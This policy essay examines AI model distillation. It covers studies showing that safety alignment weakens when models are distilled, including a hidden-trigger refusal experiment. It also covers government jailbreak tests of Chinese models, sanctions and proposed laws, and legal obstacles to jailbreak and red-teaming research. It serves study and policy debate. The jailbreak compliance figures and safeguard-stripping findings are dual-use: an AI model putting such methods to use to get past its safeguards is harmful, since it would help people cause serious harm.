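Anthropic set out the fullest version of the argument in February 2026. It wrote that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could reach foreign armies and intelligence services, or anyone at all if the lab that made the copy publishes its weights. It also argued that distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips, because a lab can copy abilities from Claude that it lacks the computing power to develop. Each of these claims could be true without the others. A copy could lose its safeguards and still be too weak to do much harm, and a lab could catch up with American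 companies and still release models with good safeguards.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

A distiller mostly collects answers to harmless questions, so its model is trained on few refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions to the model Meditron-7B and used 25,000 of the answers to train a small Llama model further, at a cost of about $12. They then gave the models 50 harmful requests, such as how to weaponise a toxin. A classifier labelled 86 per cent of the new model's answers unsafe, compared with 66 per cent of Meditron's and 46 per cent of the original Llama's.

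This evidence is weaker than it looks. By one measure, the new model's answers were less similar in meaning to Meditron's than the original Llama's were, so it was a poor copy of Meditron. The classifier also seems unreliable, because it marked two-thirds of Meditron's answers unsafe even though Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14 per cent of the requests.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that already had safeguards and trained them on harmless instructions, with a larger model from the same family as the teacher. On one test, the Llama model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 12 to 40 per cent. On another, Gemma's rose from 16 to 51 per cent. Much of the increase depended on formatting. When the training text left out the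 special markers that separate the user's words from the model's, Gemma's rate rose only to 19 per cent, though Llama's still reached 30.

The same experiment included students that learned from the instructions without a teacher. Gemma's rate reached 53 per cent without a teacher, slightly worse than with one, and Qwen's results were also similar in both cases. Only Llama did much worse with a teacher. Further training of almost any kind can therefore weaken a model's safeguards, and a ban on distillation doesn't address that. The students with a teacher also learned from its probabilities for each possible next word, which companies like Anthropic don't give their customers.

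*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) is closer to what the distiller does, because some of its student models learned only from text. The teachers had learned to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up some of the teachers' ability on standard tests, even when the text was only number sequences, but little of the triggered refusal. Harmless prompts also rarely bring out a refusal to explain nerve agents, so that refusal might be lost in the same way.

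A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that found this effect, called subliminal learning. But it appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model, so a Chinese lab distilling Claude probably can't rely on it to transfer Claude's caution.

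Anthropic is probably right that safeguards don't survive copying by default, but a developer can choose to replace them. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher model that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, passed on its safety behaviour without making the student refuse harmless requests.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

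A later Chinese model did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. However, it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

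In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

These tests show that leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but they do not show that distillation is the reason, because CAISI had no undistilled versions of the same models to compare them with. US agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of large-scale distillation, yet their models responded very differently to malicious requests. The two tests were not identical, but the difference suggests that each developer's own safety training matters a great deal.

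The comparison with American models is also partly a comparison between downloadable models and hosted services. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their providers' additional filters switched on. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so publishing the weights may matter more than whether the safeguards survived distillation.

### Dangerous abilities and export controls

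Kimi K3 is less capable than the best American models but still dangerous. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese military and public security applications use models built partly by distilling Western ones.

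It is much harder to tell how much of this ability came from distillation. Distillation can produce large gains in small experiments. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model solved 3 per cent of a set of school maths problems after training on questions and final answers, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini. On a harder set, its score rose only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. A lab building a leading model starts with a far stronger student model, so it may have less to gain.

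Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests, as a rough estimate, that distillation lets a lab approach the overall abilities of the best models with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cut the computing power a lab needed to a third (an invented figure), a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to roughly threefold.

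That estimate supports Anthropic's argument about export controls. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, also describes distillation as a way to offset limits on access to chips. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that accessing a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

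The concern about export controls applies only to particular countries, but the ban on training rival models applies to everyone, including a start-up in Ohio as well as a lab in Beijing. A provider that wants to support export controls already has a more precise term in its regional restriction.

### How much the accused firms depend on distillation

Sceptics of a ban point to DeepSeek, which Sokhansanj notes is among China's strongest developers even though Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to it than to Moonshot or MiniMax. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but he estimated that the other two firms had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model meaningfully. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

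However, Anthropic counted only the activity it detected on Claude. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed 12 models from four American companies that they said DeepSeek had distilled, so Claude may have been a minor source. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese firms' development, but their public advisory doesn't measure how much any model improved. They may have unpublished evidence, but a firm that wanted the data enough to run a large campaign could still have gained little from it.

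Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, had reached a different conclusion in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

People who build models describe distillation as most useful early in training. Beren (2026) wrote in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that it mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Lambert makes a similar argument in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He also thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3, whereas the agencies wrote that Moonshot had used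 significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3.

Comparing finished models doesn't settle the disagreement. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A steady gap could mean that Chinese labs copy each new American model or that they do similar research with fewer chips. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, a US think tank worried about distillation, accepts that test scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

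*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tested whether developers catch up with their rivals. It estimated how well a developer's previous model and the best rival model each predict the developer's next one. The estimated effect of a stronger rival was −0.078 (standard error 0.116), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is mild evidence against the idea that developers advance mainly by copying, but an average across developers could hide an effect at a few Chinese labs.

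These firms may be able to replace distillation, even if it is important to them now. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading labs, argues that independent labs distil because China lacks a developed industry selling training data. American labs can buy it from specialist companies. If Chinese labs lost access to American models, demand would probably create similar suppliers, and the setback would be temporary.

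### What the current bans leave out

The strongest objection to the safety argument is that the bans depend on whether a model competes with the developer, not on whether it is safe. A company that trained a rival chatbot on ChatGPT's answers would break OpenAI's ban on competing models even if it tested the chatbot's safeguards thoroughly. The ban would not stop a company from using those answers to train a model with no safeguards for a purpose that didn't compete with OpenAI, although other parts of the usage policy might apply.

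In ordinary practice, too, objections to distillation centre on competition. Toner told the Senate that people generally accept distillation by academics as long as they aren't building commercial rivals. American companies also distil, including Beren's employer, Zyphra, which finds it vastly cheaper than paying people to produce data. In September, China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique and accused the US of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

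A provider could defend a blanket ban as a practical shortcut, because it can't inspect a distiller's safeguards, and a rival strong enough to take its customers may also be strong enough to cause serious harm. But those reasons don't justify banning a rival that is willing to prove its model is safe.

### A clause written for safety

A provider could allow customers to train on its outputs if they registered under their real names, described the project in advance and tested the finished model before release. The contract could cap how often the model complies with harmful requests.

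Budathoki and colleagues' results show how much would depend on that limit. Suppose it were 20 per cent on the test where Gemma's rate rose from 16 to 51 per cent. Gemma would pass, at 19 per cent, only if its developer left out the conversation markers. The small Llama model would fail even before distillation, at 27 per cent. A limit on the increase would be fairer to the Llama model's developer but would allow poor safeguards to remain. Compliance would also have a drawback, because leaving out the markers removed most of Gemma's improvement at following ordinary instructions.

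Measuring refusal rates would not be enough. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but helped build attacks when nobody stated a bad purpose, so the tests would need to include tasks of that kind. The clause would also have to cover open-weight models, since users could remove the safeguards after a model passes. It might let developers publish weaker models but require them to keep models with dangerous abilities on their own servers.

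An independent laboratory or a body such as CAISI should run the tests rather than the provider, which would be judging a competitor. Sokhansanj has proposed that CAISI study whether distillation strips out safeguards and whether existing open-weight models offer the same dangerous help. If those models do, even a well-designed clause would prevent little harm.

A lab using false accounts would ignore these conditions. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* predicts that Chinese companies would probably keep distilling even if the US imposed legal penalties. The conditions would mainly help honest developers, by giving them a lawful way to train on outputs. A developer that still hid its identity would then find it harder to claim it was only following common industry practice.

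The clause would be easier to defend in court as a safety measure, and it would answer some of the antitrust objections to a blanket ban. It would not solve the problem of damages, because a model with weak safeguards may take no more sales from the provider than one with strong safeguards. A provider could charge developers for training on its outputs, but it would still have a commercial incentive to keep careful rivals out. If it refused to make an exception for a developer that had passed independent tests, it would struggle to persuade a judge that its ban was mainly about safety.

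## Sanctions, prosecution and proposed laws

A provider that sues a lab abroad needs assets it can seize and a court with authority over the lab. The US government can cut a company off from American suppliers and banks without either. It can also bring criminal charges, which don't depend on how much money the provider lost.

### Criminal charges

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret or to obtain one "by fraud, artifice, or deception". An individual faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if they knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. When a company commits the more serious offence, a court can fine it up to $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. He had copied thousands of pages about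 Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

A distiller's false accounts look like deception, but prosecutors would also have to identify a trade secret, and a model's ordinary answers are probably not one. The hidden reasoning that OpenAI says distillers extracted in July is a better candidate. Even then, to establish the 15-year offence, prosecutors would have to prove that the lab knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say only that China's government was probably aware of the campaigns.

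Under the CFAA, someone who gains unauthorised access and takes information for commercial advantage faces up to five years in prison, even if the information isn't a trade secret. As in a civil suit, the strongest case would be against a lab that opened new accounts after a written ban. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not bring charges just because someone broke a public website's terms, such as by creating a fictional account on a housing or job site.

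Wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, might be a better charge for the use of false accounts. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to get someone into a deal can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause a financial loss. A lab could still be guilty even if it paid full price for every prompt. But prosecutors must show that the lab was trying to obtain money or property, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as property, since providers usually give customers whatever rights exist in them.

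The US has no extradition treaty with China, so an indictment of researchers in Beijing might never lead to a trial, but it would make foreign travel risky for them.

### Sanctions and export controls

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires the president to report each year on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. Unless the president waives them, each company in the report must face at least five sanctions from a list that includes freezing its American assets and barring large loans from US banks. The sanctions don't require a conviction. But the Act covers only trade secrets, so it has the same gap as the Economic Espionage Act.

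The Commerce Department's Entity List has a much looser test. Officials can add a foreign company if specific facts suggest that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then need a licence to send it American goods, software or technology, and anyone who knowingly does so without one faces up to 20 years in prison. Distillation as the three agencies describe it could easily meet the test.

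Listing a company does not necessarily stop it from distilling models. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai (Zhipu) in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, and the agencies still named it among the distillers 20 months later. Chinese labs can also rent computers in other countries to use American chips without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a department rule in force since November 19 imposes licence requirements aimed at restricting this practice.

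Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November but delayed it, which one source attributed partly to American labs' improving defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Z.ai depends on distillation, but it comes from a single unnamed person. It also suggests that technical defences have already slowed a Chinese lab, which no lawsuit or sanction over distillation is known to have done.

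### The April 2026 memorandum

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the memorandum "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" (NSTM-4). It went to the heads of all executive departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Defense One (2026), he did not name any companies.

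According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios pledged that the administration would share information about the campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate with one another, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and for further policy on how distillation relates to access to advanced chips.

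The administration became more direct in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that when distillation crosses the line into intellectual property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not listed any company over distillation. No listing, indictment or sanction for distillation appears to have followed.

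### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

On April 15, eight days before the memorandum, Republican congressmen Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill to deter distillation. The US House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition also requires that the attacker get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Officials may infer the attacker's purpose from signs such as query volume or the coordinated use of many accounts.

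The distiller would meet this definition by using false accounts. The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", foreign entities that knowingly give companies in countries such as China and Russia access that an AI provider's location rules deny them. Many transfer stations would fall into this category. The bill exempts services that merely disguise people's locations so that they can speak freely online, which should protect an ordinary VPN.

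The bill's wording about breaking terms extends its reach much further. Suppose a start-up in Paris registers under its own name, pays in full, and trains a rival chatbot on ChatGPT's answers. It would count as an "entity of concern", because the bill includes any foreign company that carries out a model extraction attack, not just Chinese or Russian ones. The same conduct would be lawful under the bill if OpenAI permitted it. A private company's terms would therefore help determine whom the government can sanction, without anyone having to show that the start-up's chatbot was unsafe.

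The State Department would have to identify the attackers within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and would name them on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would vote on whether to add companies found in later assessments to the Entity List. The president could also freeze attackers' American assets and prohibit dealings with them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that is the legal basis for most US sanctions.

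In August, four senators from both parties introduced a tougher version, the US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act. It uses almost the same definitions but would require the Commerce Department to list the attackers and the president to freeze their assets. The president could waive either penalty only by certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest. Just Security had supported the discretion in the House bill because a president can offer to withhold sanctions if a lab stops its attacks. The waiver would preserve some of that bargaining power.

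The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the House bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Huizenga submitted the bill's text to the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to a larger bill. The BLADE Act went to the Senate banking committee. Neither the House bill nor the BLADE Act appears to have become law.

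### What sanctions could cost

Sanctions would also burden American companies. If the government listed Moonshot, US cloud companies would have to screen their dealings with it and its affiliates. A freeze under IEEPA would go further and could stop the American companies that host Kimi K3 from paying Moonshot. Just Security, which supports sanctions, accepts that they would raise hard questions for businesses built on Chinese open-weight models. After a freeze, a provider that had won a judgment against Moonshot would generally need a Treasury licence to collect from the frozen assets.

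In July, China's Commerce Ministry called the American approach "AI hegemony" and threatened "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially harm China's interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry claimed that many US companies distil Chinese models and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government to preserve access to those models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

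The ministry repeated the threat in September without giving details, but China has several options. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets a Chinese company sue those who help carry out foreign sanctions against it, so Moonshot could sue in China if a cloud company cut it off. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on rare earth exports soon after the US extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Both governments suspended those measures the following month. This kind of bargaining makes it hard to predict when a president will use sanctions. In April, an analyst told O'Brien of the Associated Press that President Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing.

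### Information sharing among labs

Suppose Anthropic finds 500 false accounts that use the same few payment cards. OpenAI would want those card numbers before the same operator registers with OpenAI. Several companies can already share such information through the Frontier Model Forum. But according to an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security, they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

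Such sharing would probably be lawful, because courts would judge it by the rule of reason and its security benefits are obvious. But each exchange would need its own legal analysis, and cautious company lawyers may prefer to say no. The US antitrust agencies addressed a similar worry in 2014 by stating that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress passed a law with an exemption the next year, but Sokhansanj notes that Congress had extended the law only until September 30, 2026.

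The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would create an exemption allowing AI companies to share information in good faith to prevent, investigate or reduce a security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model if they gave written notice first. According to Senator Adam Schiff's office (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026), Google supports the bill, and the attorney general could seek an injunction against a company that abused the exemption. The bill prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts unrelated to genuine security threats, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026).

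The exception for genuine threats matters because a shared ban list resembles a boycott. If three providers refused to serve a start-up that one of them had mistaken for a distiller, the exemption might defeat the start-up's antitrust claim. A trade association that backs the bill says it covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so it could also help stop someone who asks one chatbot after another for weapon instructions, though it is less likely to help a woman whose neighbour is making sexual images of her.

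Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes another proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance. The Act would not punish anyone or change antitrust law. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

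### Three views of what the law should do

Providers and their allies mainly want the Chinese labs to face greater consequences for distillation. In its June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic asked the government to keep helping it fight distillation campaigns, according to eWeek. Just Security argues that private defences can't change the labs' incentives, and that the government should start with the Entity List and keep a full asset freeze in reserve. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, doubts that the CFAA and the DTSA are enough against state-backed campaigns. It supports the House bill but wants changes to protect legitimate research.

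Sokhansanj wants the law to target fraudulent access. He favours bringing CFAA cases where the facts support them, helping labs spot false accounts, and giving labs an antitrust exemption to share what they find. He accepts sanctions as a possible tool but thinks they may be better at punishing distillation than at stopping it. He worries most that if officials start treating distillation itself as trade secret theft, companies will use the same theory in private lawsuits. Like Henderson and Lemley, he also objects to giving such control over outputs to labs that trained on other people's writing.

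Congress could answer much of this objection by removing the parts of the House bill that rely on private terms. The bill would no longer cover the start-up in Paris, but it would still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described, because they used fraudulent accounts. Providers would therefore lose little deterrence against the labs that worry them most.

Henderson and Lemley would go further and have statutes restrict harmful uses in place of private terms, although they accept that this would leave providers with fewer tools against misuse. Neither the House bill nor the BLADE Act follows this recommendation, because both depend on how a foreign company got a model's outputs and whether the provider allowed it. Neither bill covers a customer who uses an account opened honestly to plan a nerve gas attack.

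### Laws against harmful uses

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, is closer to what Henderson and Lemley recommend. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. If the person shown is an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

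If the evader posts a fake image of his neighbour, prosecutors can charge him whether he made it with a commercial chatbot, a downloaded model or ordinary editing software. They don't need to show that he accepted anyone's terms. But making the image without posting it is not a crime under this Act, although a usage policy would forbid it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult, or ask for one, without consent.

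| Rule | Who is bound | Who enforces it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's usage policy | Customers who accepted it | The provider | A closed account, and perhaps nominal damages |
| Take It Down Act | Anyone who publishes a forbidden image, and websites that host users' posts | Federal prosecutors, and the Federal Trade Commission for removals | Prison or a fine, and removal of the image |
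| California's civil law on sexual deepfakes | Anyone who intentionally discloses one without consent | The person shown | An injunction, and damages without proof of a specific loss |
| Federal ban on biological weapons | Anyone in the US, and Americans abroad | Federal prosecutors | Up to life in prison |

California's law solves two of the problems with enforcing a usage policy through contract. The neighbour can sue even though she never dealt with the provider, and any damages go to her. She still has to identify the man she is suing, and he may have no money to pay.

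A usage policy has the advantage of applying earlier than criminal law. Asking a chatbot how to grow anthrax is not usually a crime in itself, and prosecutors who charge someone with attempting to make a weapon must prove that he intended to make one and took a substantial step towards doing so. A provider can close a user's account after a few suspicious prompts and report him to the police, who can search his home.

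Statutes also can't cover everything that usage policies forbid. For example, the First Amendment prevents Congress from banning much political disinformation, but a private company can refuse to help write it. If providers couldn't enforce their own rules against uses like this, many of those uses would face no restriction in the US.

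## Consequences for safety research

Usage policies also apply to people who test models in good faith. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to grow anthrax has to ask it, and may break the same rule as someone who wants to grow it. Researchers are also easier to sue than most of the people providers worry about. While a distiller uses false accounts from another country, a university researcher usually has an account in their own name, works in a jurisdiction where the provider can sue, and publishes a paper explaining what they did.

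### Research that breaks the terms

Testing safeguards is the clearest breach. OpenAI forbids users to bypass its safety mitigations and Moonshot bans jailbreak attacks, so a study of jailbreaks breaks their terms unless the provider has given permission. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the published research on such flaws. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

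Sending prompts by script through an API is ordinary use, and analysing the answers usually breaks no rule. But a large study can look like distillation. Jahan and Sun could freely send the 48,000 questions they put to Meditron because anyone can download the model. A study of that size on Claude, run from one account, would generate about 70 times as many exchanges as the average fraudulent account did in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026. A cap on each account would therefore stop the researcher long before it stopped the distiller. The US agencies also advise altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which could spoil a researcher's data without the researcher knowing.

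Training a small model on the outputs is harder to classify. A small model built to study whether safeguards survive distillation doesn't obviously compete with ChatGPT, so a ban on training rivals may not cover it, though Moonshot's ban on using Kimi Code to train any other model would. Such experiments also let outsiders check the providers' claim that distillation is dangerous, so a strict reading of the bans would protect that claim from scrutiny.

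Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using downloadable models. Longpre and colleagues reported that much of the research used Meta's Llama models, partly because nobody can close the account of someone who runs a model locally. But Meta's Llama 4 policy prohibits removing safety measures, which some of these studies do. Results from Llama also may not apply to the commercial models that most people use.

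### Suspensions and deterred research

Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Their paper omits most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how common the suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons.

One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, has publicly described how Midjourney banned him after he showed that its image generator could produce close copies of film stills and characters. Midjourney then banned two more accounts that he opened to finish the project, and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that trying to violate other people's intellectual property rights could lead to legal action or a permanent ban.

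In another case, researchers testing jailbreaks left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main study, partly because its developer, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. They managed only a small experiment on it. They tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

Research that never happened is harder to measure. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people in the field, not a systematic survey. Researchers said they were unsure what they could publish, sometimes shared findings only with close friends, and might choose milder attacks to avoid trouble. The paper could understate the problem because the sample left out people who had been too worried to start, or overstate it because the paper was arguing for legal protection. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre also mentioned the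 worry that researchers who offend a company could lose the chance of a future job there.

No provider appears to have sued a safety researcher for breaking its terms. The closest example is from the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, where OpenAI accused the newspaper in February 2024 of hacking its products to make them reproduce articles. The Times was OpenAI's opponent in court, but its tests were much like red teaming.

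A provider that sued a researcher would probably recover as little as it would from the evader. Henderson and Lemley cite the effect on research as one reason courts should not enforce such terms. For most researchers, losing the account is a more realistic threat than a lawsuit, because they may need it for all their other work.

### The safe harbour proposal

Many software companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who look for security flaws and report them responsibly. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to extend this promise to research on any behaviour their usage policies forbid, including hate speech and abusive images.

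The proposed legal safe harbour would require the company to waive its claims under its terms and section 1201, and to treat the research as authorised under the CFAA. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. The company could not decide alone who had acted in good faith, so a researcher could defend their conduct in court.

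A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The proposal therefore included a technical safe harbour, under which companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers and offer a transparent appeal to any they did penalise. It would also bar companies from restricting research because the results might embarrass them.

These promises would not protect anyone from criminal charges. Generating some images is a crime whatever the purpose, and only a government can make an exception. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

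### What companies have promised since

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read a draft and added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, and reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith.

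A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. A policy IBM issued that month (IBM, 2025) shows the usual limit. It covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which includes a bug that exposes customers' data but might not include a chatbot that gives worse loan advice to Black customers.

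Companies have been more willing to pay for particular kinds of testing. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. These bounties give selected people permission to attack a specified system. OpenAI's programme for biological risks was useful for fixing flaws, but it required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, which made it a poor substitute for published research.

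HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. It applies only to companies that adopt it. HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security research settles disputes better than leaving them to the company's sole discretion. HackerOne tells researchers to ask about borderline conduct in advance, and tells both sides to look to common practice in the field if they disagree about good faith.

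### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201's ban on circumvention. In the round that began in 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked for one that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, academics and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including harmful outputs. Copyright owners, a trade group for app developers, and the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption opposed the exemption.

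The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office thought the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but it opposed the exemption because it found that the obstacle was the companies' control of their own services, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change.

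The Office also doubted that the research involved circumvention. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban uses a valid password in the normal way, and someone who spaces out requests to stay under a rate limit is complying with the limit. On jailbreaks, the Office concluded that neither safety filters nor trained refusals meet the definition of an access control, because an almost infinite variety of prompts will pass. A filter also processes a cleverly worded prompt in the same way as any other, so the prompt does not bypass or disable it.

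The exemption's supporters had no example of a project abandoned because of section 1201. The Copyright Office added that granting an exemption could do harm by implying that similar research was illegal without one.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult, agreed with it about accounts and rate limits but supported an exemption. The NTIA thought that jailbreaking a model to extract its system prompt was circumvention if the model had been trained not to reveal the prompt. It also gave more weight to researchers' fears, because violating section 1201 can cost much more than breaching a contract. If a court counted each of 10,000 jailbreak prompts as a separate violation, the minimum statutory damages would be $2 million.

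Supporters of the exemption still saw some benefit in the outcome. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the finding that common research techniques don't violate section 1201. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Cohen, wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the finding had reduced researchers' legal risk. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, said in Alger (2024), *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, that companies had often used the DMCA against security researchers.

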